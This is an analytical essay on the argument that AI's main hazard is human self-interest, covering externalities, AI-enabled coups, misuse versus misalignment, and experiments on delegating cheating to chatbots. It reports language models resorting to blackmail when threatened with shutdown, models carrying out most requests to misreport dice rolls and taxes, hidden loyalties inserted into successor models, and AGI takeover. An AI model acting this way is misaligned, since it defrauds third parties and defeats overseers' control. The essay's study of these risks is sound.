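# Hazards of combining powerful AI with human self-interest

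## The argument that human self-interest is itself the hazard

Many researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how. Proponents of one argument say that ordinary people, companies and governments could bring about a disaster with AI that works much as they want it to, because they put their own interests first and AI lets them act on those interests faster, more cheaply and with fewer people in a position to stop them. This argument doesn't assume that a machine escapes control and acts against the people who built it, as in the best-known account, or that a terrorist uses a capable machine to kill on a huge scale, as in another.

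In this argument, self-interest means giving more weight to one's own gain, or that of one's family, firm or country, than to the effects on everyone else. It need not involve malice. A manager who skips a safety test to save her employees' jobs acts from self-interest in this sense, and so does a minister who accepts a danger to foreigners to protect his own country.

### The premises

The argument has five premises and a conclusion. The word "principal" in them means the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI acts.

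1. Advanced AI will do much of what its principals want.
2. Principals are largely self-interested.
3. AI removes limits that used to hold self-interest in check, such as the need for willing helpers, the cost of a project and the time it takes.
4. The people who decide whether to deploy an AI bear little of the risk.
5. Competition penalises caution.
6. So misuse or careless deployment is likely, unless institutions change the incentives.

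Misuse means deliberately using an AI in a way that harms others. Careless deployment means releasing or using an AI without adequate checks for its risks, but with no wish to do harm. Premises 1 to 3 mostly support the prediction of misuse, and premises 4 and 5 mostly support the prediction of carelessness, so a reader could accept one prediction and reject the other.

The obvious reply is that people also cooperate and hardly anyone wants to die. Much of the dispute is about how far these facts reduce the hazard.

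Premise 3 matters more than it may seem to because it is the natural answer to an objection. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 AI Impacts list by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, includes the claim that people who broadly agree on what is good today might, with much more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. It also gives the objection that the same is true of anything that empowers people, so the claim fails to show that AI is unusually dangerous. Money and electricity also let a person do more, but someone with a very large and harmful project has still had to recruit other people, who could refuse, leak the plan or quit. If AI can replace those people, it differs from earlier tools in a way that matters, but otherwise the objection stands.

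The conclusion also doesn't establish a threat to humanity's existence, because carelessness may be common and still do limited damage. In AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a wiki page on how competition can force outcomes that nobody wants, Grace and her co-authors concede that AI could worsen such competition without threatening humanity's existence, and that they know of no case with an outcome that bad. An argument for catastrophe would need a further claim about the scale of the damage.

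### How it differs from other worries about AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts usually sorted AI risks into misuse by unethical people and accidents in which a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and so on a single person or machine that should have behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back, at the situation in which people make their choices. They called this a structural perspective. They argued that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if any one person behaved better, because someone else under the same pressure would do what that person declined to do.

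The argument's best illustration is a crash in early 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. In this account, nobody wished anyone harm, and better software would not have helped because the detection software had worked. This is one crash at one firm, and a regulator could have required the brake to stay on, but it shows how career and market pressures can lead to an apparent accident.

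The structural perspective covers more than the argument from self-interest does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also apply it to wars that frightened governments enter without intending to, which are caused as much by uncertainty as by anyone's pursuit of gain. Premises 4 and 5 are structural in their sense. Premise 2 is about motives, and someone could reject it and still worry about structural risks.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, classifies harms by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. In this taxonomy, the self-interest argument mostly concerns many actors with no common plan. A plot by one small group and a machine with hostile goals of its own belong in other categories. AI Impacts similarly has separate entries for AI agents whose goals conflict with human welfare, dangerous technologies that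 AI helps to spread, humans whose values differ, and competition that leaves everyone worse off. The self-interest argument combines the last two.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If engineers learned to build perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its user or owner intends, whether or not the intention is good, that would remove most of the danger from machines with hostile goals. But it would do nothing about a self-interested owner, and it would strengthen premise 1. Screening out terrorists would help against a few malicious users, but it would not address a problem that lies with the typical customer.

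### Two ideas from economics

Premise 4 depends on the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. AI Impacts gives the example of a company that could switch to a less dangerous pesticide. The switch would cost more, and the harm from the cheaper pesticide falls largely on other people. In the same example, if every company can use AI to look for better pesticides, some will also use it to look for pesticides whose harms are harder to trace back to the seller, which makes the existing externality easier to exploit.

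Premise 5 depends on the idea of a collective-action problem, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Overfishing is the standard example. Suppose ten boats share a bay. An extra net brings its owner 100 euros' worth of fish this season and cuts future catches in the bay by 300 euros in all, or 30 euros per boat. The owner is 70 euros better off, so he buys the net. All ten owners reason the same way, and each gains 100 euros and loses 300. An owner who holds back alone gives up his 70 euros without saving the fish, because the other nine still buy nets.

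Real fisheries bear some resemblance to the bay. The share of the world's fish stocks at sustainable levels fell from 64.5% to 62.4% in two years, according to the 2026 assessment by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), as reported by the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries (MSC, 2026). Some of the fall may reflect a change of method, since the newer assessment covers more stocks. In Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), the FAO's Manuel Barange says that people are too quick to blame illegal fishing, which he considers a problem but a smaller one than poor management. Proponents of the argument take much the same view of AI. They think that criminals do some of the damage, but that most of it comes from everybody else acting under weak rules.

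### Where the argument comes from

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the general pattern famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons, though economists had already analysed fisheries in similar terms. The application to AI is more recent, and two versions set out the reasoning at length.

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes and speaks about global catastrophic risks, gave his version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a recorded conversation with the podcast host Nate Hagens (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023). He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. People and organisations pursue narrow goals, and whoever gets better at reaching a narrow goal also gets better at shifting harm onto whatever the goal leaves out. This doesn't require malice. He imagines an agency that fights hunger and whose budget depends on the number of people it feeds.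 Its staff may ruin topsoil and kill pollinators to raise that number, and if they refuse, they lose their positions to people who will do it.

He adds that a technology that gives its users an advantage soon stops being optional. His example is a people who revere the buffalo and decline to harness it to a plough. They will have less food and fewer children than neighbours who accept the plough, and in time the neighbours will prevail. He presents this as a thought experiment and says history did not go exactly this way anywhere.

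Schmachtenberger argues that AI differs from other technologies in how widely it combines with other tools. It can improve bioengineering, advertising, drones, finance and the design of chips for further AI, whereas a nuclear weapon doesn't make its owner better at bioengineering or advertising. People who build AI for a good purpose therefore make every other purpose easier to pursue. His main claim is that AI is less a new item on the list of global dangers than "an accelerant to all of them". He still lists a fully autonomous AI with its own goals as a separate danger from AI that serves human goals.

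This argument is a chain of reasoning with little evidence behind it. Schmachtenberger says he is not an AI expert, and his examples show that competition can spread a harmful practice, but not how often it does. His story of the plough also does not account for cases where rules and customs have kept advantageous practices in check.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. They start from experiments in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, resorted to blackmail when a test scenario threatened their continued operation. They see this behaviour as human, though many observers took it as a sign of something alien in the machine. In their view, the models have learned from the written record of human dealings, which is full of ultimatums, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts, and blackmail is the extreme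 case of bargaining between unequal parties.

Sornette and colleagues see the chief risk as advanced AI amplifying "human intelligence, power, and contradiction". They argue that societies have always pursued incompatible aims, and survived because information travelled slowly, decisions took time, and the damage from a bad policy usually stayed local and partly reversible. They call these obstacles frictions. When capability grows faster than the institutions that govern it, they argue, people settle into behaviour that is rational for each of them but destructive for all, even if no one intends the result. In their view, even a technically aligned system can do harm if the organisation that deploys it rewards speed over safety.

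The paper's most concrete case is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs that reacted to each other within milliseconds helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices. The crash fits the paper's thesis that speed and tight connection can make an efficient system unstable. But finance is also one of the fields where, as the paper acknowledges, competing firms accept deliberate delays and limits because they all fear a cascade. The paper offers no new data and no model for estimating how much friction AI removes, or when too little remains.

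Sornette and colleagues consider one good objection, that giving everyone the same powerful tools may level differences between people and keep any one party from dominating. They accept this for simple contests with fixed rules. But they argue that in an economy or in world politics, new tools keep making new kinds of action possible, and that history suggests a few well-organised parties exploit these first.

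### The main doubt

The premises describe people as competitors, but people are also neighbours, parents and signatories of treaties. They keep agreements even when this disadvantages them, and the risk would fall on them too. Hagens asks Schmachtenberger why a company that wants profit would build something that might kill everyone and so make its profits worthless.

Schmachtenberger responds with the example of nuclear weapons. Each new arsenal raises the chance that everyone dies, including its owner, but countries have built them anyway because each feared being without one. He adds that the people who press ahead tend to be those who least believe in the danger. So a general wish to live may not restrain the people who make the decisions.

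Sornette and colleagues concede that humanity has one common objective, to persist, but they regard it as a constraint that rules out one outcome and gives no guidance on trade-offs among the rest. They cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem supports their view less than they suggest, because one of those conditions is that when everybody prefers one outcome to another, the collective ranking must rank the first higher. A unanimous preference for survival therefore causes no difficulty. The difficulty starts when people disagree about how much risk of disaster to accept for how much benefit. That problem is narrower but still serious, because nearly all the choices people face about AI are of that kind.

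Self-interested governments have also cooperated. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The missile treaty lasted thirty years before the United States left it in 2002. Fisheries offer a smaller-scale example. The FAO estimates that 72.6% of the catch it assessed for 2023, by volume, came from sustainably fished stocks. This is higher than the share of stocks that are sustainably fished, which Mongabay reports the FAO attributes to more effective management of the larger, more productive stocks. People can solve a collective-action problem when enough is at stake and someone is in charge. AI might even help calm a race by giving rivals better information about who is ahead, since AI Impacts notes that they race hardest when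 they are unsure who will win.

None of this refutes the argument, because its conclusion already includes the condition "unless institutions change the incentives". The argument therefore depends on whether institutions can do that. Fishing communities can see their catches shrink over years and have time to change the rules, and governments could measure the ozone layer. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, such cooperation takes a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, the means to monitor it and the power to punish those who cross it. The record of past cooperation is encouraging if AI's dangers appear slowly and visibly, but it is a much weaker guide if the first clear sign is the disaster.

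Any of the premises could be false even if the others are true. The sections below test each one, starting with what happens when an AI faithfully carries out a self-interested wish.

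## What follows when AI does what self-interested people want

Suppose engineers learn to build AI that is perfectly aligned to its user. A landlord with two hundred flats buys one. It answers tenants' messages, compares plumbers' prices and drafts leases, and both he and the tenants are better off. Then he asks it to work out which tenants know least about their rights, so that he can raise their rents first, and it does so because it is aligned to him.

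The software in this example works properly. Whether there is a hazard depends on how many owners make requests like the last one, how much harm those requests do, and what used to stop people from acting on them.

### Whose wishes an aligned AI serves

People who speak of aligning AI with "human values" sometimes mean a moral ideal, such as a just society, and sometimes mean what actual people want. The market favours AI that does what its buyer wants. Anyone who hires an assistant expects them to work for their employer, and would turn down an applicant who promised to work for humanity as a whole. Training also favours what people want, because a company can easily collect thousands of opinions on which of two cover letters is better but has no comparable way to collect judgements on which of two actions makes society fairer.

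Most people mainly want things for themselves and those close to them. In 2019, voluntary gifts and charity made up 3.1% of a typical US household's spending, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The very rich also give away a small share of what they have. Forbes found that the 400 richest Americans on its 2023 list had donated more than $250 billion, less than 6% of their combined net worth. Proponents of this argument infer that aligned AI will work much like a large rise in income, and that people will spend the new income as they spent the old.

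That may well be right, but it doesn't yet amount to a hazard. The figures show that people seldom go out of their way to help strangers, whereas premise 2 has to support the claim that they will harm strangers, or at least tolerate harm to them. Most selfish wants are harmless. Asking an AI for a cheaper mortgage or a better holiday endangers nobody. In a market, selfish people also have to offer others something of value before they can buy anything. The law forbids the crudest ways around that, and selfish people have reason to obey it because they want to avoid fines.

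Meat is a harder case for the optimist. Many people who eat it dislike the suffering of farm animals and will admit this in private. Few give it up, even though the sacrifice would be fairly small, because they would bear it and the animals would get the benefit. Trade and law do little to help, because they mainly protect those who have something to sell or the standing to complain. This suggests that aligned AI is most dangerous to those who can neither bargain nor sue. Some proponents have the same worry about AI systems. If systems that could suffer were more productive, their owners would face the same choice as people who eat meat. This is speculation, because nobody knows whether such systems are possible.

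Some people accept all this but worry more about moral and strategic mistakes than about selfishness. They expect selfish wants to be easy to satisfy once everyone is far richer. People with large moral ambitions would then direct most of the resources, so much would depend on whether their ideas are good. They also class wars and reckless races as strategic errors, because even selfish parties would do better without them. Their opponents reply that ordinary economic motives have shaped history more than moral reasoning has. People today are many times richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share, and it is unclear whether selfish wants ever run out.

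This disagreement is partly about labels, but the label affects the remedy. Good advice can correct a mistake, but it would not have helped the ten boat owners in the bay, because none of them miscalculated when he bought the extra net. An excellent AI adviser, loyal to one owner and asked only about his own profit, would have told him to buy it.

Ten owners with such advisers could also bargain with one another. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would negotiate their way out of harms like this one. In practice it takes a lot of time and money, and AI might reduce both by drafting the agreement, estimating each boat's catch and detecting cheating. The owners might even want to buy, together, an AI that held them to a bargain they would otherwise break, much as someone might want an AI that nags him into exercising. This possibility weakens the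 link between selfish owners and bad outcomes. But a bargain among ten boats does nothing for the village down the coast whose people also depend on the fish, and bargaining won't last long if one party can simply take what it wants.

### Takeover by an AI or by its owner

The case for trade and bargaining assumes many owners of roughly similar strength. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine what happens without that assumption. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at virtually every kind of intellectual work, and assume that it could overpower humanity if it tried. If the AGI's goals differ from the ones its designers intended, it would have a reason to seize power and resources, which help with almost any goal, and people could lose control of their future. If its goals match those of its owners, the owners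 would have the power to dominate everyone else. They could take control covertly or manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human being deserves that much trust. If several people had access to the AGI, any one of them might try to take control.

Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity therefore has a reason to believe that the people in charge of an aligned AGI could do so too. A sceptic who doubts the second claim could use the same reasoning to doubt the first. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this and present their argument as conditional on the first claim, which many researchers believe.

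A human owner, unlike a hostile machine, may be decent. But *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, an online forum post, argues for pessimism because the few people with early access to the most capable systems would probably end up fighting one another. Their obvious first moves would be to make themselves smarter and longer-lived, and then to gather more computing power. The fight would favour whoever is willing to do whatever it takes.

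One reader of the post objected that this is ordinary misuse, which societies already try to prevent. The same reader thought that power mostly frees people to do what they were already inclined to do, and that some billionaires, such as Bill Gates, seem sincere about helping others. Another reader expected that whoever controlled AGI would keep everybody else in material comfort, because the cost would be negligible and only a sadist would refuse. This last argument is a persuasive reason to think mass death is less likely, but the people it describes would depend on somebody else's goodwill for their comfort, with no say in what happened next and no way to regain it.

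Simon Friederich, whose work Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build on, has argued that the dilemma is inescapable because a completely aligned AGI by definition tries to do what its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. Alignment is always alignment to somebody, and the danger is to whoever that leaves out. An AGI that served every being whose interests count morally would leave out nobody. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned well enough not to seize power but too loosely to carry out an owner's elaborate plot. Or it might be obedient enough for a misuser to direct but not reliable enough to refuse harmful requests, which would be the worst combination.

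An AI may share its owner's goals as they stand today, or it may keep following them as they change. An owner with a long and complicated scheme needs the second kind, because he will revise his instructions along the way. An AI that shares only his present goals is harder to misuse, but it can drift out of line with him, which brings back the danger of an AI takeover. So avoiding misuse does not logically require accepting a takeover, or the reverse. How far the two risks trade off against each other depends on the methods engineers use.

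### What alignment methods make easier

The most common methods teach a model from feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers and say which they prefer. Engineers use these comparisons to train a second model that predicts human approval, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Constitutional AI, a variant from the AI company Anthropic, replaces the human judges with a language model. In both cases developers usually aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless.

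Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that these methods plausibly raise the risk of misuse, because a system that hasn't been trained to be helpful or honest is of little use to someone who wants to misuse it. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes the system useful to everyone, so harmlessness training has to prevent misuse. It often fails, because users find wordings that get around it and a tiny amount of further training can override it. The method itself can be used for good or bad goals. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that their technique also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

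Representation engineering raises the same concern. Researchers identify patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen those patterns while the model runs. They can just as easily strengthen dishonesty. Many safety researchers also want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals from outside. This protects against an AI with bad goals, but it also lets whoever gets hold of the AI give it different goals.

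Who can exploit a method depends on their access to the model. Anyone with a chatbot can try to talk it out of its restrictions. Retraining requires fuller access, and representation engineering requires access to the model's inner workings, which only the developer has for the leading closed models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can use all these methods. Designers can use them whether or not the weights are published. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think misuse by designers is the most straightforward scenario, and add that a government or an employer could coerce the designers.

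This is an argument from how the methods work. It does not measure how much any one of them adds to the danger, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter necessarily speculative. Nor do they conclude that engineers should give up on alignment, which may still be worth its price. They look instead for ways to soften the tradeoff:

- Research on robustness tries to keep an AI's behaviour stable when it meets strange or hostile inputs. It blocks some misuse without offering a new way to steer the system, although a very robust AI with badly chosen goals would be hard to correct.
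- An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, by virtue of its abilities. The trouble is commercial, since few buyers want an assistant that resists them.
- An AI that served everyone's interests would threaten nobody in principle. In practice, somebody with the right access could retrain it.
- Most governance measures, such as slowing races between developers or requiring outside risk assessments, seem to lower both risks together. Publishing model weights is an exception, because it spreads the means of misuse but also keeps power out of a few hands.

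The governance route looks the most promising of these. It is also the one that depends most on self-interested people agreeing to it.

### Rulers who no longer need willing helpers

Before he had an AI, the landlord would have needed a letting agent to pick out the vulnerable tenants, and the agent might have refused or told a newspaper. Premise 3 is that AI removes such obstacles. Losing this check on one landlord matters little, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how losing similar checks could help a small group use AI to seize power over a state.

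Even dictators today depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy running. Forethought argues that established democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. AI that could do all this work, including robots able to replace soldiers, would let one leader rule without their consent. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. The leader could even replace the allies who had helped him gain power.

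A group could seize power without taking control of the whole state. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army didn't intervene. Forethought worries about even partly automated armies for the same reason.

An AI's loyalty to one person could also be hidden. The head of an AI company who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might eventually run military equipment. According to Forethought, inserting such a loyalty unnoticed would have been very difficult in 2025 because it took a large amount of technical work by people who might reveal it. It would be easier if AI did the work. A leader might also keep the best systems to himself and use them to plan campaigns,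 find gaps in the constitution or break into other people's computers.

Slower routes worry Forethought as well. Governments often hold legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce neglected laws against his opponents alone. A state that lived off taxes on a few AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as states rich in oil often do, and would have less reason to keep them content. (People might also lose influence through millions of separate decisions to adopt AI, which is a different process and needs no would-be ruler.)

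*mythos and ai enabled coups*, another forum post, argues that a model with strong hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, lets a small group attack important digital systems faster and with less expertise. Once rival and open models catch up, it argues, fewer people would be needed to cause disruption at a critical moment. The post assumes that the capability will spread as quickly as earlier ones did. Causing disruption also falls far short of governing, and defenders can use the same tools.

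There are three reasons to give premise 3 less weight. The scenarios in Forethought's report assume AI that outperforms the best human experts in strategy, weapons design and hacking, which is well beyond what existed in 2025. Human refusal is an imperfect check, since enough people took part in each of the 200 coups to carry it out. Leaders would also face resistance along the way, as Forethought expects strong pressure for military and government AI to obey the law as well as the person in charge.

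Ordinary self-interest can create an opportunity to seize power without anyone plotting at first, though the ambition to exploit it is much rarer. In one of Forethought's scenarios, some engineers at an AI company want its systems to refuse unethical instructions, but managers persuade the company that this would hurt productivity. The systems then follow any legal order, including orders that could later help someone seize power. In another, a head of state insists during a crisis that robot soldiers obey him, which he has some right to demand as commander-in-chief. These people want an efficient firm or a reliable army, and may only later notice that it could help them seize power. Forethought thinks many would-be usurpers are opportunists of this kind.

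### Nielsen's case that power matters more than control

Nielsen (2025) takes this line of thought further in *ASI existential risk*, which discusses artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. He thinks the central question is how much destructive power these systems confer, whether people or machines use it. Most debate instead concerns whether ASI would escape human control. He doesn't deny that it could, but he objects that people who find an escape implausible dismiss the whole danger, while people who find it plausible focus on alignment and think they have dealt with the danger.

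Nielsen's underlying worry is that nature may contain a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but he suggests engineered viruses as a candidate. He argues that ASI would speed up the search whether or not anyone meant to find such a technology, because the same deep understanding serves good and bad ends. Few people want to end the world, but he argues that many want to dominate others, and that colonial powers often destroyed peoples who were in their way, out of indifference. He thinks that if such technologies were within reach, competition for power would push people towards dangerous uses of them.

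He also argues that alignment research can make things worse. His main example is RLHF, which made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press to accept. That helped make it one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, and its success set off a heavily funded race to build more powerful systems. He compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. She needs it, but if she trains nothing else she will swim worse. Companies pay for the kind of safety that makes their products attractive, but nobody pays them to protect strangers from what other people will do with the technology.

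Nielsen's case against alignment work depends on how much that work speeds up dangerous capabilities, and it is hard to tell from the single example of ChatGPT how large the effect was. If ASI will arrive at roughly the same time with or without this work, an aligned one still seems better than a misaligned one. Nielsen also acknowledges a historical objection. Someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have predicted ruin, and would have been wrong, because people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen replies that it would be foolish to assume that institutions will improve fast enough this time. That is fair, but neither he nor anyone else has an estimate of how fast they need to improve.

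### Models that refuse

AI need not do whatever its owner says. Companies already train their models to refuse some harmful requests. Forethought also wants them to add rules against helping with coups to the documents that set out how a model should behave. Its proposed rules include obeying the law, refusing to help anyone get round a company's security, and refusing to insert hidden loyalties. It also wants companies to log how people use the models and review the logs, since a plot may look innocent in any single conversation.

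Rules for what an AI should refuse to do are difficult to write. Lobbying is legal but can be a step towards a takeover. Attackers and defenders both begin by looking for weaknesses in software. In a constitutional crisis, when two authorities disagree about what the law requires, an instruction to obey the law gives an AI little guidance. A cautious rule also reduces productivity, which gives a power-hungry leader a respectable reason to remove it.

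Forethought argues that powerful people have a self-interested reason to accept such limits. Nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power, so even the powerful are safer if nobody can. This argument is strongest early on, before anyone has pulled ahead. Some limits are also hard to undo later. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would object to losing their share of oversight.

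Nielsen is more doubtful that refusals will last. A company may build a model that refuses, but armies, intelligence agencies and some open-source developers will want one that doesn't, and they can use much the same techniques to get it. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen thinks there is a lasting imbalance between builders of unrestricted systems, who have the clear goal of understanding reality as well as possible, and builders of safe ones, who have to keep agreeing on where the limits lie.

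Refusals therefore restrain some people much better than others. They are weakest against people who hold a model's weights, who are also best placed to do enormous harm. They work better against customers of mainstream products, who lack the skill and patience to retrain a model. Premise 2 is largely about these customers, but they can still switch to a competitor with laxer rules, and a model that refuses only illegal requests will help them with anything that is merely unkind. So the landlord might get what he asked for, though he might never have asked a human agent for it. Experiments can test whether people want worse things done when a machine will do them.

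## Whether people behave more selfishly when AI acts for them

If many people would ask a machine for things they would be ashamed to ask of a person, AI weakens the scruples that used to hold them back, as well as carrying out selfish wishes they would have acted on anyway. Researchers have tested this by letting people cheat for money, or share it, through a machine. Some results support the worry, and others suggest the opposite.

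### Cheating at dice through a machine

Many people pass up profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest or be seen that way by others. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, call this discomfort a moral cost. They suggest that a machine can lower it by letting people benefit from a lie without having to state it themselves. The makers of one review-writing tool, for instance, faced sanctions because it turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims, so users could publish false reviews without making up the claims themselves.

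The researchers tested the idea in 13 experiments, several of which used a standard task from research on dishonesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in US cents, and nothing stopped them from reporting a higher number than the die had shown. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The sums are small, but earlier research has found that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling outside the laboratory.

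In the first study, the researchers randomly split 597 participants, roughly representative of the US population, into four groups. Participants in one group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had a simple program report for them, and each group instructed it in a different way.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
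| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Stated which number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

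The less participants had to spell out, the more likely they were to cheat. To cheat by writing rules, they had to tell the program explicitly to turn a 2 into a 6, for example, whereas those who set a dial could leave the details to the machine. Köbis and colleagues had predicted this difference, but they had not expected honesty to fall among the people who wrote rules as well. That result suggests that lying gets easier as soon as something else files the false report.

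The figure for the dial deserves some suspicion because the researchers counted participants as honest only if they chose the notch at the accuracy end. People who set the dial at random would have been counted as honest one time in seven, or 14%, which is almost exactly the rate the researchers found. But random choices would have put only one in six of the participants counted as dishonest at the profit end. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the work, reports that between a third and a half of them went there. The pattern also held when the researchers relabelled the dial, and when they compared total reported rolls instead of the categories. Many participants therefore did want the extra money, though some who chose a middle notch may have seen it as a compromise and not as a lie.

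In a second study of 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, whichever way of instructing it they had, and their honesty fell by nearly the same amounts as in the first study. The researchers had predicted that more people would hand over the task when they could be vague about it. That didn't happen, though those who used the program did take advantage of the chance to be vague.

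In a supplementary experiment, participants saw past reports by each human or machine agent and chose an agent to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Requests that people refuse and machines carry out

People can instruct a language model in the same words they would use with a person, so human and machine agents can be compared fairly. In the third study, 390 participants each wrote two sets of instructions for reporting the dice rolls, one for a human agent and one for a chatbot. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents, and OpenAI's GPT-4 acted as the chatbot.

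About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to what participants said they had intended. That is close to the rate among people who wrote rules and far below the rate among people who used a dial. The researchers found no clear sign that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. When people have to put a request into words, they seem to ask for much the same thing whether a machine or a person receives it.

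Human agents carried out 42% of fully dishonest instructions, such as "please cheat for the maximum", while GPT-4 carried out 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. The researchers paid the human agents up to 50 cents for matching what the writer wanted, yet many of them gave up the money and reported the true rolls. Köbis and colleagues also swapped the instructions written for people with those written for the machine, without telling either agent, and the gap remained.

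Of the 390 participants, 55 asked the machine for full cheating. If all 55 had depended on human agents who complied at the rate above, about 23 would have got what they asked for, compared with about 51 with GPT-4. Full cheating would more than double without anyone becoming greedier.

This is the best direct evidence for premise 3, the claim that AI removes the need for willing helpers. It also shows that needing willing helpers was an unreliable check, since more than four in ten people were willing to lie for a stranger in return for a few cents. An employee whose job is at stake might be more willing, or might refuse more often because the lie is worse.

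The fourth study replaced the dice with a tax declaration. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, on which they owed a 35% tax. The tax went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity that most of them strongly supported. Human agents carried out 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 carried out 61%. In this study, participants also intended to cheat slightly more when they briefed a machine. On average, they wanted it to declare 83% of their income, against 85% for a human agent. The difference is statistically reliable, and Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points would matter to a tax authority. But independent readers could see no difference between the instructions given to machines and those given to humans.

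Part of the problem is that the models had no rule against this kind of cheating, so the researchers tested three warnings on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. Without a warning, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating at dice, and the others complied with 98%. The mildest warning was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, the next was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest was an outright ban on misreporting. The researchers placed each warning either at the end of the participant's request or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model and that users don't see.

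GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat under all six arrangements. The three newer models kept cheating in most cases under five of them, and mostly stopped only when the request ended with an outright ban. The models were more cautious about tax, perhaps because people widely recognize tax evasion as wrong, but they still usually complied when given no warning.

Adding a ban on cheating to the request isn't a very useful safeguard. Someone who wants to cheat won't add one, so the company that runs the service would have to do it automatically, with a separate ban for every task that invites cheating. Köbis and colleagues suspect that newer models are harder to correct because developers have optimised them more strongly to please users, though they say the cause remains unclear.

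### How much weight the cheating experiments can bear

A person who cheats for an extra 25 cents might never defraud a customer. Larger stakes would bring more temptation but also more guilt and more fear of getting caught, and the experiments can't show which effect would be stronger. Cheating in the dice task cost only the researchers money. All the participants lived in the United States. In the tax study, the researchers excluded 298 of 993 recruits, mostly because the instructions those recruits gave made no sense.

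The models are also dated, since the researchers tested them in January 2025 and the newest had come out the month before. Developers may since have trained their models to refuse such requests, or may have made them more obedient, so the 93% should not be used as an estimate for current systems. The human results should remain valid longer, because they depend on what people feel when they give an instruction, not on how capable the AI is.

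It is reassuring that, after trying every option, 74% of participants in the dice and tax studies said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. Köbis and colleagues conclude that people should always have the option not to delegate, perhaps as the default. But the task was dull and took a few minutes, and a company that can replace a department with software won't decide based on whether its staff enjoy the work.

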